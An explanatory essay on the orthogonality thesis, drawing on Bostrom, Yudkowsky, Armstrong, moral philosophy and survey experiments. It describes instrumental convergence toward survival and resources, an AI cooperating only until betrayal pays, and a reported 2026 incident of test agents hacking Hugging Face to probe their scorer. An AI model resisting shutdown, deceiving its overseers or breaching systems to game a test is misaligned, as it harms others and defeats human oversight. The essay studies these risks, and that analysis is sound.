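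Armstrong describes a cruder way to build such a mind. Many people held at gunpoint would solve equations or push buttons in whatever order the gunman chose, and the threat wouldn't change how intelligent they were. Armstrong proposes putting the gunman and the victim into one program. A simple component counts the cubes and threatens to erase the rest of the system if the number stops rising. The rest is highly intelligent and values its own survival above everything. This intelligent part would resemble Marvin in having an assignment but no interest in cubes. But the program as a whole would aim for cubes in many kinds of situations, which is roughly what Dung requires of a system with a goal.

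The easiest step to question is the one from a mind that makes cubes for money to a mind that makes them because it wants cubes. The woman who sells cubes has a family, gets bored and is perhaps curious about things unrelated to titanium, and these traits may be part of what makes her resourceful. A mind that wanted only cubes might neglect basic science. Yudkowsky replies that it would study electromagnetism as long as it expected the knowledge to help it make more cubes. If a critic can see that curiosity is useful, a sufficiently intelligent cube maker can see it too, and can decide to explore widely without valuing exploration for its own sake.

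The woman can stop making cubes when the orders stop, but a superintelligent cube maker would also have to keep its goal while it redesigned itself. Yudkowsky accepts that the thesis would be in doubt if this turned out to be especially difficult for goals other than kindness. He reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks there is some significant probability that only certain goals can remain stable in powerful, realistic systems, perhaps only goals about the system's own sensory data. This isn't Christiano's leading hypothesis, and it would be bad news if true, because goals that are friendly to people might be among those that don't last.

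Many people follow the argument but still feel that the cube maker is missing something. Yudkowsky and Soares address this feeling in a dialogue between two birds from an alien species that evolved to find it correct to have a prime number of stones in a nest. The birds consider thirteen correct and nine incorrect. One of them worries that if other aliens don't care about this, the birds' nests must be arbitrary. His companion disagrees. She says an alien could learn to calculate which nests are correct in the birds' sense, just as it could learn to predict which jokes they find funny, but it wouldn't be delighted by either. He then suggests that aliens who travel among the stars would be rich enough to spare a few resources for correct nests. She replies that correct nests wouldn't be even a low priority for such aliens.

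The dialogue puts human readers in the position of the indifferent alien. We can count the stones in a nest and see that nine isn't prime, but we feel no urge to add or remove any, and a course in number theory wouldn't give us one. *Why are you imagining a smart AI doing such stupid, trivial things?*, on the same website, makes a similar point about the cube maker. The cube maker makes no factual mistake when it turns down a chance to be happy, because happiness is not a cube. It might also have many elaborate preferences besides making cubes, satisfy them with the energy of a few stars, and spend the energy of all the other stars on cubes.

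The bird story is less persuasive as an argument. It presents concern for others as similar to concern for prime numbers, and someone who believes in objective moral truths will say that the two differ, because suffering would be bad even if no species minded it. But the argument from payment doesn't depend on the bird story. It is about what would control the machine's actions, and the believer still has to explain how moral truths would come to control those actions.

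Yudkowsky develops this point with another of Hume's ideas, that one can't derive what ought to be from what is. He describes a paperclip maker that considers only factual questions, such as how many paperclips a given action would produce. This machine wouldn't disagree with people about right and wrong, because it would never work out what is right or wrong. For the same reason, its behaviour wouldn't be evidence that all moralities are equally good, so one can accept the orthogonality thesis without being a moral relativist.

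### What someone who denies the thesis must claim

Armstrong defends the thesis by spelling out what someone would have to believe to reject it. He starts with AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent. For any reward signal, in theory no other agent can outperform AIXI at maximising it by more than a fixed amount. A designer can pair any measurable goal with a reward signal, so in theory a supremely intelligent agent exists for each such goal.

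No computer could carry out AIXI's calculations exactly, so Armstrong extends the argument to ordinary machines that could be built. He supposes that an agent like AIXI has the goal of counting sand and designs such a machine to do the counting. If the design would succeed, a highly intelligent sand counter could exist in our world, even though its designer could not.

Someone who denies the thesis therefore has to name a goal, such as counting sand, and claim that no efficient real-world system could have it. According to Armstrong, this person must also hold that a designer with unlimited intelligence and time would fail to make such a system, and that any human or alien society would fail too, even if the humans tried for a million years with huge resources and every incentive. They must hold that no pattern of rewards could train such a system and no environment could cause one to evolve.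 They must even hold that a rich and determined society could not achieve the goal by its own efforts, since Armstrong counts a society pursuing the goal as a system with that goal. To rule out moral objections as a reason for the designers to fail, he imagines a truthful and powerful being that threatens to destroy them if they do, and promises that nobody will ever run the design.

Anyone who denies the thesis must also say that nobody could build an oracle, by which Armstrong means a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about the world. If we had one, we could connect it to a much less intelligent machine whose goal was to count sand. The machine would use the oracle to predict the result of each possible action, then choose the action that best served its goal. Together they would form a superintelligent system devoted to counting sand.

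Armstrong suspects that the opposing view is appealing partly because of its wording. It sounds plausible that all rational beings would come to share a morality, but ridiculous that all super-efficient algorithms would end up performing the same task. He quotes an online commenter who wondered how strong a chess computer would need to be before it started feeding the hungry.

The denier's extravagant-sounding commitments are weaker evidence than the length of the list suggests because, as Armstrong says, they all derive from one claim, that no efficient system could have the goal. Anyone with a good reason to accept that claim would accept the rest. For example, mathematicians have proved that no general method exists for dividing an angle into three equal parts with only a ruler and compass, so they accept that aliens with a million years to look for one couldn't find it either. The list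 does show how strong a reason the denier needs, and for the goal of counting sand, it is hard to think of one comparable to the mathematicians' proof.

AIXI also supports the thesis less than it first appears to. Yudkowsky notes that AIXI-tl, a computable version, can care only about direct functions of its sensory data, such as a reward signal. If that signal came from an electronic counter on the beach, the agent might do best by tampering with the counter and ignoring the sand. So AIXI shows that an extremely intelligent agent could pursue any goal defined by its sensory data, but not that it could pursue any goal about the world itself. Yudkowsky answers that the thesis requires only that each goal have at least one suitable design, not that every design suit every goal.

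Armstrong's example of the threatened society has a similar limitation. If people count sand to escape destruction, counting is only an instrumental goal. Their success would show how competently a group could pursue that goal, but Armstrong would still need something like the argument from payment to show that an equally competent agent could have it as a final goal.

He claims less about the superintelligent systems that people could actually build. He thinks it very unlikely that all of them would converge on a few goals, because designers who wanted something else would try to prevent it. But he finds it more plausible that some kinds of goal would be unreachable.

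### From possible to likely

Some critics accept that a brilliant sand counter could exist, but object that people who worry about AI argue as if they had shown that one is likely. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, an online essay, makes this objection to the paperclip maker example. The essay accepts that the example illustrates that intelligence doesn't guarantee human values, but argues that it also tacitly assumes a stupid goal would survive unlimited reflection. A commenter on the forum summary of Beren's post similarly says that the thesis is trivially true as a claim about possibility, but that people use it to argue that a crude AI with a silly goal will become superintelligent and keep the goal.

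Picturing intelligence and goals as perpendicular axes on a graph can mislead, because people often use "orthogonal" to mean "uncorrelated". Height and weight also go on perpendicular axes, but on a chart of real people the points cluster, since taller people tend to be heavier. A man two metres tall who weighs fifty kilograms is possible but very rare. Armstrong's claim that high intelligence puts extremely little constraint on an agent's final goals can mislead in the same way. It could mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, which his arguments support. It could also mean that knowing an agent's intelligence barely helps us predict its goals, which would need a different kind of evidence.

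Yudkowsky argues from the number of possible minds that at least one would want paperclips. If it takes a million bits to specify a mind, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and any of them might have that goal. He admits that this reasoning would work for almost any property. It applies equally to a mind that wants only to help people, so it supports the claim that both minds are possible but doesn't help predict which one a developer will produce.

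The charge is unfair to some of what the thesis's defenders have written. Yudkowsky says explicitly that the thesis has no bearing on what a researcher would want to build. He and Soares say that any method of growing an AI will make some preferences easier to instil than others, and they argue separately that current methods tend to instil strange and unintended ones. Another commenter on the summary says that the usual worry is about an AI whose useful goal becomes slightly distorted as the AI grows more intelligent, not about one that is silly from the start. Bostrom's paper is easier to misread because he goes, within two sentences, from saying that an AI with a trivial goal is conceivable to saying that such an AI would be easier to create than a human-like one.

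*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* also argues that powerful minds with trivial goals are unlikely. A paperclip maker would have to preserve its idea of a paperclip through every revolution in its understanding of physics, while competing with rivals that pursued intelligence and power directly and had no such idea to preserve. The author expects the rivals to win, though not to be kind to people. The argument depends on how much competition there is, and the author admits that one system might defeat its rivals early and then shut out new ones. A commenter adds that ants are enormously successful without being very intelligent. For now, developers decide which AI models survive, and they have reasons to keep a model besides its ability to outcompete every other mind.

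The mere possibility of a highly capable AI with trivial goals matters to developers. Yudkowsky uses the thesis to argue that people could build a nice AI, but that if they tried and made a mistake, the AI would not automatically become nice anyway. A developer who accepts this can't rely on an AI's intelligence to give it good goals.

### How a trivial goal can have large effects

Bostrom's paper gives a reason to worry about a highly capable AI even if its only goal is to count grains of sand. Agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, because those means are useful for almost any goal. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence, and the means he lists are survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. A machine that counts sand and one that calculates the digits of pi have different final goals, but both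 could use more computers, and both would achieve less if somebody switched them off.

A small, finite goal doesn't necessarily lead to modest behaviour. Bostrom considers an AI that wants to make just 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to repeatedly check that there were 32 and that they met the specifications. Similarly, suppose the sand counter is 99% sure of its total, and a recount would make it 99.9% sure. If it scores a correct total as 1 and an incorrect one as 0, the recount raises its expected utility from 0.99 to 0.999, a gain of only 0.009. Later recounts would add even less. But if recounting has no downside and the AI has nothing better to do, it will keep recounting and will want more equipment for the task.

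If the sand counter treated each recount as a loss of 0.01, it wouldn't do even one. Bostrom makes his claim about the 32 paperclips only for an agent with no relevant loss to consider. A developer might therefore try to make an AI treat the resources it uses, or the disruption it causes, as a loss. The loss would have to be the right size, because at 0.001 per recount, the first recount would still be worthwhile.

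Bostrom mentions other limits. An agent without advanced technology may find that extra resources aren't worth the effort of getting them, and one with powerful rivals may find nothing left to take. Even intelligence is not always worth having. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain. A sand counter with reliable expert advisers might not need to become more intelligent either.

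Instrumental convergence can also make a trivial goal hard to detect. An AI that is earning money and acquiring computers might want to count the sand on Boracay or to cure malaria, and its early behaviour could look much the same either way. While people control the electricity supply and the ferries to the island, the sand counter has good reason to help them. Bostrom warns that if such an agent came to expect better results from destroying people than from cooperating with them, it would change its behaviour at once while still pursuing the same goal.

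An incident in July 2026 suggests that AI agents can already seek means of this general kind, even for an aim as modest as doing well on a test. During a test of their hacking skills, agents run by the AI company OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test's scorer worked. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said in an interview that the agents also worked hard to get better internet infrastructure, sometimes on the grounds that such a general capability might help the group. The test had accidentally set them tasks they couldn't solve legitimately, which may have encouraged unusual methods, and the incident doesn't show whether they wanted anything for its own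 sake.

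## What makes a goal trivial

Most people would call counting the sand on Boracay a trivial goal for a superintelligence. They could mean that the goal is simple to describe, easy to satisfy, unimportant to anyone else, or not worth wanting. A goal can be trivial in one of these senses but not in the others.

Ridding the world of malaria takes no longer to describe than counting sand, but it is very hard to do, matters to millions of people, and is well worth wanting. A woman who hopes to hear Bach's Mass in B minor before she dies has an easy goal, since a recording lasts about two hours. But her goal isn't simple to describe, because someone who had never come across the piece would need the whole score to know which sounds she meant. A widower who learns Old Norse to read the sagas alone, and tells nobody, has a goal that is unimportant to others, though most of us would think it worth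 having. A king who wants every map in the world to show his country slightly larger than his neighbour's has a goal that isn't worth wanting, even though it would require mapmakers, spies and possibly an army, and would matter a great deal to the neighbour.

People who are reassured that a machine's only goal is to count sand may be confusing these senses of "trivial". Nobody cares about the total, but counting the sand could greatly affect people who live by the beach. A simple goal can also be impossible to satisfy fully. For example, a short program can calculate the digits of pi, but it will never finish because there are infinitely many.

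We can judge the first three kinds of triviality by the length of the goal's description, the resources it needs and its effects on other people. It is less clear how to judge whether a goal is worth wanting, though people usually have this standard in mind when they feel that the sand counter has missed something. Philosophers have invented several characters with petty or peculiar desires to test whether such a standard exists.

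### The grass-counter and the happy Sisyphus

In *A Theory of Justice*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1999) imagines a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and supports himself by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Like the sand counter, he uses his abilities only to pay for his counting.

Rawls defines a person's good by the plan of life that the person would rationally choose after careful thought. The definition doesn't specify what the plan should contain, so Rawls accepts that counting blades of grass is good for a man who enjoys nothing else. Rawls would be surprised to meet such a man, and would first look for another explanation, such as that the man dislikes company and counts grass to avoid it. But if the man's nature is to enjoy only counting grass, and there is no feasible way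 to change this, a rational plan for him will centre on that activity.

Rawls is describing what is good for the man, and doesn't claim that counting grass makes the world better. He also requires rational plans to be consistent with justice, so the man couldn't seize a public park. The condition about changing him also matters, because if he counts for pleasure and a pill would let him enjoy friendship as well as grass, he has a good reason to take it. The sand counter would have no such reason, since its goal is the count itself and friends would take time away from counting.

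In Greek myth, the gods condemn Sisyphus to roll a stone up a hill forever, and every time it rolls back down. The philosopher Richard Taylor (1967), in *The Meaning of Life*, uses the story as a picture of meaningless existence. He thinks the task is meaningless because nothing comes of it, not because of the pain or effort, since rolling a pebble would be just as pointless. If Sisyphus instead moved many stones to the top and they became part of a beautiful and lasting temple, the work would have a point.

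Taylor then supposes that the gods, out of perverse mercy, put a substance in Sisyphus's veins that makes him want to roll stones. The work itself stays the same, and Taylor at first insists that it has gained no meaning. But then he imagines Sisyphus finishing the temple and having nothing left to do except look at it for eternity, which sounds infinitely boring. He also notices that human achievements crumble, and that most of our effort goes into raising children who will do much the same things. He concludes that the meaning we find in life comes from our own will to do what we are doing, and that Sisyphus has this kind of meaning too once he wants to roll stones.

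This is a problem for anyone who calls the sand counter's goal pointless because nothing lasting will come of it. Most human goals are pointless by that standard too, and the sand counter does produce a count. Saying that somebody implanted the machine's desire doesn't help, since we didn't choose our own basic desires either. Taylor also defended a more demanding standard in another essay, *The Meaning of Life (III)*, where he says that lives are meaningful only if they are creative. This would exclude Sisyphus however much he enjoyed himself.

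Susan Wolf, in *Meaning in Life and Why It Matters* (2010), agrees that a meaningful life needs satisfaction, but thinks the satisfaction must come from something worthwhile. On her view, the happy Sisyphus fails this test because rolling stones isn't worthwhile, and a doctor who saves lives but feels nothing for her work lacks the satisfaction. Wolf suspects that the substance in Sisyphus's veins must have either deceived him about stone-rolling or dulled his mind.

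Rawls's grass-counter seems to be neither deluded nor dull. He knows exactly what he is doing, and he is clever enough to make a living from difficult mathematics. His enjoyment of counting grass therefore gives us no reason to expect highly capable minds to avoid such pursuits. The sand counter doesn't need to find its work fulfilling. It only has to choose whatever leads to more counted grains, so it could lack both of Wolf's ingredients and still work well. Wolf admits that she has no complete theory of what makes something worthwhile. Most readers will agree with her that rolling stones isn't, but we can't infer from their agreement whether the activity itself lacks worth or people just don't value it.

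### Future Tuesdays

Is it a mistake in reasoning to want something that isn't worth wanting? We usually criticise a desire for its effects. For example, someone who wants to watch the late show every night may end up too tired for things she cares about more. The philosopher Donald Hubin calls a desire "noninstrumentally irrational" if it can be rationally criticised for reasons that don't depend on the effects of having it.

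Parfit believed that some preferences are irrational in themselves, and his best-known example is a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays. In the passage that Bostrom quotes, Parfit stipulates that this indifference is a bare fact about the man. When a Tuesday arrives, he cares about the pain as anyone would. The online essay *Examples of Irrational Desires* (2007) faults him for making arbitrary distinctions and failing to treat like cases alike, and compares him with another of Parfit's characters, an altruist who cares about other people only if they are within a mile.

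But Parfit also showed how hard it is to say which distinctions are arbitrary. In *Rationality and Time* (Parfit, 1984), he describes Proximus, a man who cares less about a pain the further in the future it is. We might tell Proximus that a pain won't hurt less just because it comes later. He could reply that a pain doesn't hurt less just because it is someone else's, yet we think it rational to care more about our own.

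Parfit also imagines waking up in hospital with no memory of the day before. Either he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday, which a drug has made him forget, or he will have one hour of it later today. He would be greatly relieved to learn that he had already had the ten hours. Most of us would feel the same and wouldn't think this irrational, although we would be preferring a life with nine more hours of agony. So a critic of the Tuesday man has to explain why it is reasonable to care less about a pain because it is past, but not because it falls on a Tuesday. The natural answer is that the day of the week is irrelevant to how much a pain matters, but this is more or less what the critic was trying to show.

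Sharon Street defends a version of the man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). According to an online reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), her character, Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday pain all week, including on Tuesdays. He feels the pain but remains calm, as a Buddhist monk might on hot coals, and this makes his indifference seem much less mad. Street distinguishes Indy from someone whose attitude changes at midnight. That person would be in conflict with himself, because on Monday he would book a painful operation for the next day, and on Tuesday he would try to get out of it.

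Street holds more generally that things matter to an agent only from the standpoint of what the agent already values. She writes of "ideally coherent eccentrics", whose strange values are consistent and survive any amount of reflection. She thinks such people make no mistake, because there is no standard beyond their own values. On this view, the grass-counter would be making no mistake either, and neither would a sand counter with consistent goals.

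According to the reply, Indy isn't really indifferent to Tuesdays as such. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could work out that it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. He cares about suffering, and he happens not to suffer on that day. The reply then imagines a machine that can give him either intense suffering on Tuesday, after convincing him that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself from the pain, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he cared about suffering on Tuesdays all along. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as Parfit's original character.

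This choice shows that Street's defence gets much of its appeal from Indy's calmness. The choice doesn't refute her general view, because she could say that someone who chose Tuesday would be extremely strange but consistent. The reply then relies on an intuition that people who share Street's view may not have.

The underlying disagreement is about whether an agent can have reasons that don't depend on what it wants. Parfit thought it could, and Parfit (2001) says that facts give us reasons, whereas the rationality of our desires and acts depends on our beliefs. If a man falsely believes that his hotel is on fire, it may be rational for him to jump into a canal, though he has no reason to. A superintelligent sand counter couldn't appeal to a false belief like this, because it would presumably know the relevant facts. But Smith, in *Parfit's Mistaken Metaethics*, thinks Parfit's arguments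 against those who base reasons on desires are mistaken.

Even if Parfit is right that indifference to pain on future Tuesdays is irrational, a desire to count grains of sand may not be. The man in his example cares about his own pain in general, and will care about this pain when it comes, so his indifference conflicts with other things he wants. The sand counter's desire needn't conflict with any other desire.

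Bostrom thinks we can leave all this open if we only want to predict what a machine will do, because an agent can have an irrational preference without being unintelligent.

### Growing out of petty pursuits

Perhaps a capable mind will lose interest in petty pursuits even if nobody proves to it that they are petty. Children who learn chess often stop playing noughts and crosses without anyone convincing them that it was irrational.

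John Stuart Mill argued along these lines in *Utilitarianism* (1861). He said that to find out which of two pleasures is better, we should ask people who know both. If all or almost all of them strongly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, then it is the better pleasure. Mill was confident that these judges would prefer a way of life that used their higher faculties. He thought that no intelligent person would agree to become a fool, even a more contented one. A fool might disagree, but Mill discounted that opinion because the fool knows only one of the two ways of life.

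Mill knew that some people who can enjoy poetry come to prefer idleness. He answered that they had lost the capacity for the higher pleasure, often through lack of use. This may be true of many, but it makes his claim hard to test, because he can disqualify any judge who comes to prefer the lower pleasure.

The sand counter wouldn't qualify as one of Mill's judges either. It might have read everything people have written about poetry, but the judges have enjoyed both pleasures, and the sand counter may not enjoy anything. The judges' agreement could show at most what beings capable of both pleasures prefer, and all of the judges are human.

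Rawls says that Mill came very close to stating what Rawls calls the Aristotelian Principle. It holds that, other things being equal, people enjoy using their abilities, and enjoy it more the more developed or complex those abilities are. Someone who can play both chess and checkers will therefore generally prefer chess, and someone who can do both algebra and arithmetic will generally prefer algebra.

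Rawls pictures activities in chains, where each activity uses all the skills of the one before it and some others. People tend to move up a chain until the strain of learning outweighs the extra enjoyment, or until going further would take time from something they like better. This is why we don't turn tying our shoelaces into an elaborate ritual, though Rawls thinks a prisoner with little else to do might invent new ways to carry out his daily routines.

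Rawls fairly clearly meant this principle to apply to humans and not to all minds. He calls it a psychological law and a feature of human desires "as they now exist". His evidence comes from everyday life and the behaviour of children and some of the higher animals, and he suggests that natural selection favoured creatures with this tendency. He says he introduced the grass-counter to show that his account of a person's good would hold even if the principle were false. Natural selection didn't produce AI systems, so we would need another reason to expect them to prefer complex activities.

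A mind that did follow the principle might still keep counting, because the principle doesn't favour any particular chain. The grass-counter could progress from square lawns to irregular ones, and then learn to estimate the grass in a whole city from samples. His hobby would then be complex enough to use most of his mathematical ability, but anyone who had thought it wasn't worth doing would probably still think so.

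### Curiosity and boredom

A mind may also need certain drives to become highly capable. A sand counter that never investigated anything wouldn't discover a better sieve, and one that never got bored might use the same bad method forever. So we might expect any very capable mind to have curiosity and a dislike of repetition, and these could draw it away from counting sand.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue against this in *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. They distinguish the useful work that curiosity does from the feeling that makes humans do it. Any capable agent has to find things out, but it could do so by calculating how much a piece of information would help. In its standard form, the calculation is

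value of information = (best expected result after learning it) − (best expected result without it)

where the first term is an average over everything the agent might learn.

Suppose the sand counter's old sieve handles 100 million grains a day. A new sieve has a 0.3 probability of handling 200 million and a 0.7 probability of handling only 50 million, which averages 95 million. Without testing, the sand counter would keep the old sieve. If it could first find out which sieve was faster, it would use that one and expect to count 0.3 × 200 + 0.7 × 100 = 130 million grains a day, 30 million more than with the old sieve. Trying the new sieve for one day lowers that day's expected count by 5 million, so the trial increases the expected total if even one more day of counting remains, and the sand counter would run it without feeling curious about sieves.

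Boredom is useful because it stops people from repeating one thing when they might find something better. A planner can handle this problem by weighing exploration against exploitation. In the textbook example, a player has limited time and many levers that give different rewards. The player does best to try some levers, then stick with one until time runs out.

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat tasty cheesecake. It might spend a million years and the resources of a whole galaxy trying every plausible kind, then devote its remaining galaxies to the best one and eat that until the end of time. It would know that a human would find this boring, but it wouldn't care. It would have no reason to make itself capable of boredom, just as a driver who already opens her car door whenever she needs to get in has no reason to take a drug that makes her love opening car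 doors.

The strongest objection is that curiosity often leads to discoveries that nobody could have valued in advance. Someone might dig up an odd patch of soil for no particular reason and find buried treasure, without ever having a list of possible results and their probabilities like the one the sieve calculation started with. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a planner could learn from past cases that odd things sometimes turn out to matter, and then make a policy of investigating them whenever this took little effort.

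This shows that a planner could manage without curiosity, but the AI systems people build may not be planners of this kind. No real system can calculate the value of investigating every patch of soil, so it will need quick habits for deciding where to look. If training rewards those habits because they lead to useful discoveries, the system may come to value discovery for its own sake, as humans seem to have done through evolution. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that something like this could happen in language models, though they expect the resulting drives to differ from human curiosity.

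They also suggest that an AI that began with a drive like curiosity might well replace it with a more efficient calculation. This seems inconsistent with their argument that the cube maker wouldn't alter itself to pursue happiness, since it would then make fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that valued discovery for its own sake would have a reason to keep valuing it. They make an exception for an AI that prefers to investigate things in an emotional way, but this leaves open how often training would produce one.

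An AI with a lasting love of discovery might still not pursue anything important. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people long thought Thor's anger was a great explanation for lightning, while the far more useful mathematical explanation often bores students. A curious AI could have equally odd tastes and might find sand more fascinating than anything else.

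## Whether moral knowledge or reflection would change the goal

Even if neither curiosity nor boredom would make the sand counter stop, it might stop once it understood that other things matter more. Many people seem to expect this of an intelligent machine, and psychologists have measured how strongly they expect it.

### What people expect of an intelligent machine

Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, ran nine experiments with about 3,900 participants, most of them British. In one experiment, 695 people read about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI, described as rated by experts as extremely high or very low in either intelligence or morality. The participants then rated the agent's intelligence, morality, trustworthiness and danger from 1 to 7. They expected a highly intelligent agent to be more moral than one with very low intelligence, whether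 it was Tom or OmegaAI.

In another experiment, some of the 739 participants rated an agent twice, before and after a scientific breakthrough that made it vastly more intelligent. The agent was either Tom, who took a pill, or OmegaAI, which benefited from an advance in machine learning. Participants thought the breakthrough made both agents more moral, but the increase was larger for the AI.

These participants may have meant by "moral" only that an intelligent AI would know a lot about right and wrong. To address this possibility, Myers and Everett told participants in three later experiments to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve whatever goal the agent has. They then asked separately about moral competence, such as knowing moral norms and explaining why an act was wrong, and about moral motivation, such as wanting to help others and avoid harm.

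Participants expected greater intelligence to increase both moral competence and moral motivation. Among 362 people who read about the breakthrough, the expected increase in moral motivation had an effect size (the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes) of 1.07 for OmegaAI and 0.56 for Tom. In the last experiment, 365 people said directly how they thought the breakthrough would change the agent. They expected moral competence to change most, but they also expected a substantial increase in moral motivation, about the same for Tom and OmegaAI.

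In the last experiment, the participants expected the breakthrough to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous, so they weren't simply complacent. Across the nine experiments, greater intelligence sometimes increased the danger people saw in an AI, sometimes reduced it and sometimes made no difference.

The participants' expectation may also be less naive than it looks. Before the breakthrough, OmegaAI had very low intelligence and may not have seemed to want anything, so some participants may have meant only that a clever machine could have motives. One of the three questions about motivation was also partly about whether the agent was unbiased, which takes skill as well as goodwill. Or participants may have assumed that the developers would take care of the AI's ethics, though Myers and Everett find this harder to believe because the story mentioned only an advance in intelligence.

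Myers and Everett accept that more capable AI systems currently tend to match human moral judgements more closely, but they attribute this largely to deliberate safety training. If they are right, people who expect a clever AI to be good may often be correct for the wrong reason, and could be badly mistaken about an AI that hadn't had the training.

### Knowing what is right

Philosophers discuss a more careful argument for the same expectation:

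1. There are objective moral truths, which don't depend on what anyone thinks.
2. A superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to do what it ought to do.

Moral realism is the claim that there are objective moral truths. A strong form of moral internalism is the claim that sincere moral judgements necessarily motivate whoever makes them. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, calls the combination of views that would make a superintelligence act morally the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He is sceptical of it, but says that if it were true, we could expect even a superintelligent paperclip maker to give up paperclips for something better.

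Many specialists accept at least part of the argument. Dung cites a 2020 survey of professional philosophers in which 65.35% of metaethicists (who study the nature of morality) accepted or leaned towards moral realism. Of the metaethicists, 41.18% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 44.80% favoured externalism, the view that someone can sincerely judge an act to be right and feel no pull towards it.

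However, the argument needs both realism and internalism. If the two views were independent, about 27% of metaethicists would hold both, since 0.6535 × 0.4118 ≈ 0.27. Dung thinks that realists are more likely than other philosophers to be externalists, which would make the share lower than 27%.

Many internalists hold a weaker claim than step 3, that a sincere moral judgement motivates a person if she is, for example, psychologically normal or practically rational. A man with severe depression may sincerely judge that he ought to ring his sister and still feel no inclination to do it. On this view, the sand counter could make sincere moral judgements without being motivated by them, because a machine that wants only to count sand is not psychologically normal.

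Other internalists say a moral judgement always brings some motivation, but stronger motives, such as the sand counter's desire to count, can outweigh it. But even a weak moral motive could matter a great deal if it made the machine drive its diggers around a village when the detour took only a minute.

### The amoralist

Dung accepts the strong form of internalism for the sake of argument, but thinks it still wouldn't make a superintelligence moral. His reply relies on the amoralist, a standard character in this debate who understands morality very well but is completely unmoved by it. She might be an ethics professor who writes excellent papers and gives her friends good advice, but never feels any urge to follow it.

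Strong internalists usually admit that such a professor could exist. They deny only that she sincerely judges anything to be right. They might say that she uses "right" to mean what other people call right, or that she hasn't fully mastered the word, but they wouldn't say that she lacks intelligence.

So internalism defines what counts as a moral judgement, but doesn't predict what a clever mind will come to care about. A football club might similarly say that nobody is a true supporter unless he wants the team to win. By that definition, a statistician who can recite every result since 1920 but doesn't mind who wins isn't a true supporter. Neither the definition nor learning more results will make him want the team to win.

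A superintelligence could be in the statistician's position. Dung imagines one that says killing is wrong and then, without hesitation, turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalists would say that it hadn't made a genuine moral judgement, but that wouldn't stop it from killing people.

The argument from moral knowledge therefore depends on what "know" means in step 2. If knowing a moral truth requires only the professor's kind of understanding, a superintelligence would presumably have it, but internalism wouldn't imply that it was motivated. If knowing a moral truth requires making a genuine moral judgement, a superintelligence that knew one would be motivated, but we can't assume that intelligence alone would lead it to make that judgement.

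A moral realist could object that the professor is missing something that a mind far superior to ours would see. Bostrom allows that some moral facts may motivate anyone who fully understands them. But he thinks full understanding might require a faculty that an agent could lack while being superb at prediction and planning.

It would be odd, though, if ethics were the one gap in a superintelligence's understanding. A scientist might reason brilliantly about everything except evolution, which he refuses to believe in, but we wouldn't expect a superintelligence to have a gap like that. We would expect it to master calculus and to see that there can't be a married bachelor, although nobody can observe a number or an impossibility. Someone who thinks moral truths are similar will expect a superintelligence to discover them too. People have also reasoned their way out of some of the attitudes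 that evolution gave them, so perhaps a machine could do the same with whatever its training gave it. Someone who argues this way can admit that the sand counter is conceivable but will say that the orthogonality thesis is far from obvious.

Dung could accept most of this. He and the doubter disagree about what a superintelligence would do once it had worked out what it ought to do. The doubter thinks a mind that reasons well will start to pursue whatever it recognises as worth pursuing. Dung's defence relies on the claim, close to Hume's, that something can motivate a superintelligence only if it contributes to a goal the system already has.

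The comparison with evolution doesn't settle this disagreement, because the scientist can correct his mistake by changing a belief, while the sand counter would have to change its goal. Dung's opponents may reply that good reasoning can change goals as well as beliefs, but they still need to show that it can.

Häggström suggests assigning a probability to the Moral Realism Tall Order. Suppose a careless developer's superintelligence would have a 0.2 chance of destroying humanity if the Tall Order is false, and no chance if it is true. Someone who gives the Tall Order a probability of 0.5 should then put the risk at 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. This halves the risk, but a 10% chance of destroying humanity is still unacceptably high.

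An AI that acted on the moral truth might still be dangerous to us, because the moral truth might not favour human survival. Häggström cites Bostrom's discussion of the case where the right thing to do is to create as much pleasure as possible. A superintelligence that acted on this would rearrange matter into whatever form produced pleasure most efficiently, which is unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom proposed a compromise in which the AI would convert almost all of the accessible universe and leave us the Milky Way.

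### Two senses of intelligence

Perhaps a superintelligence would give up a petty goal by thinking about it carefully, as people sometimes do. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, develop this idea while criticising the standard argument that AI threatens humanity's existence. They say that the argument has two premises:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
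2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

They think each premise is true on a charitable reading, but that "intelligence" then means something different in each. It means general intelligence, which is like human intelligence but greater, in the premise about control, and instrumental intelligence, which is skill at finding the means to a given goal, in the premise about goals. If so, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the premises are about different kinds of intelligence.

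To illustrate the difference, Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with the general of an army. The soldier finds good ways to carry out his orders and stay alive. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and she may decide to lose the battle to win the war.

We might avoid the ambiguity by using "intelligence" to mean general intelligence throughout. Müller and Cannon argue that a superintelligence with general intelligence should be able to reflect on its goals and revise them. For example, a person raised to count sand could ask herself whether it was worth doing, and stop.

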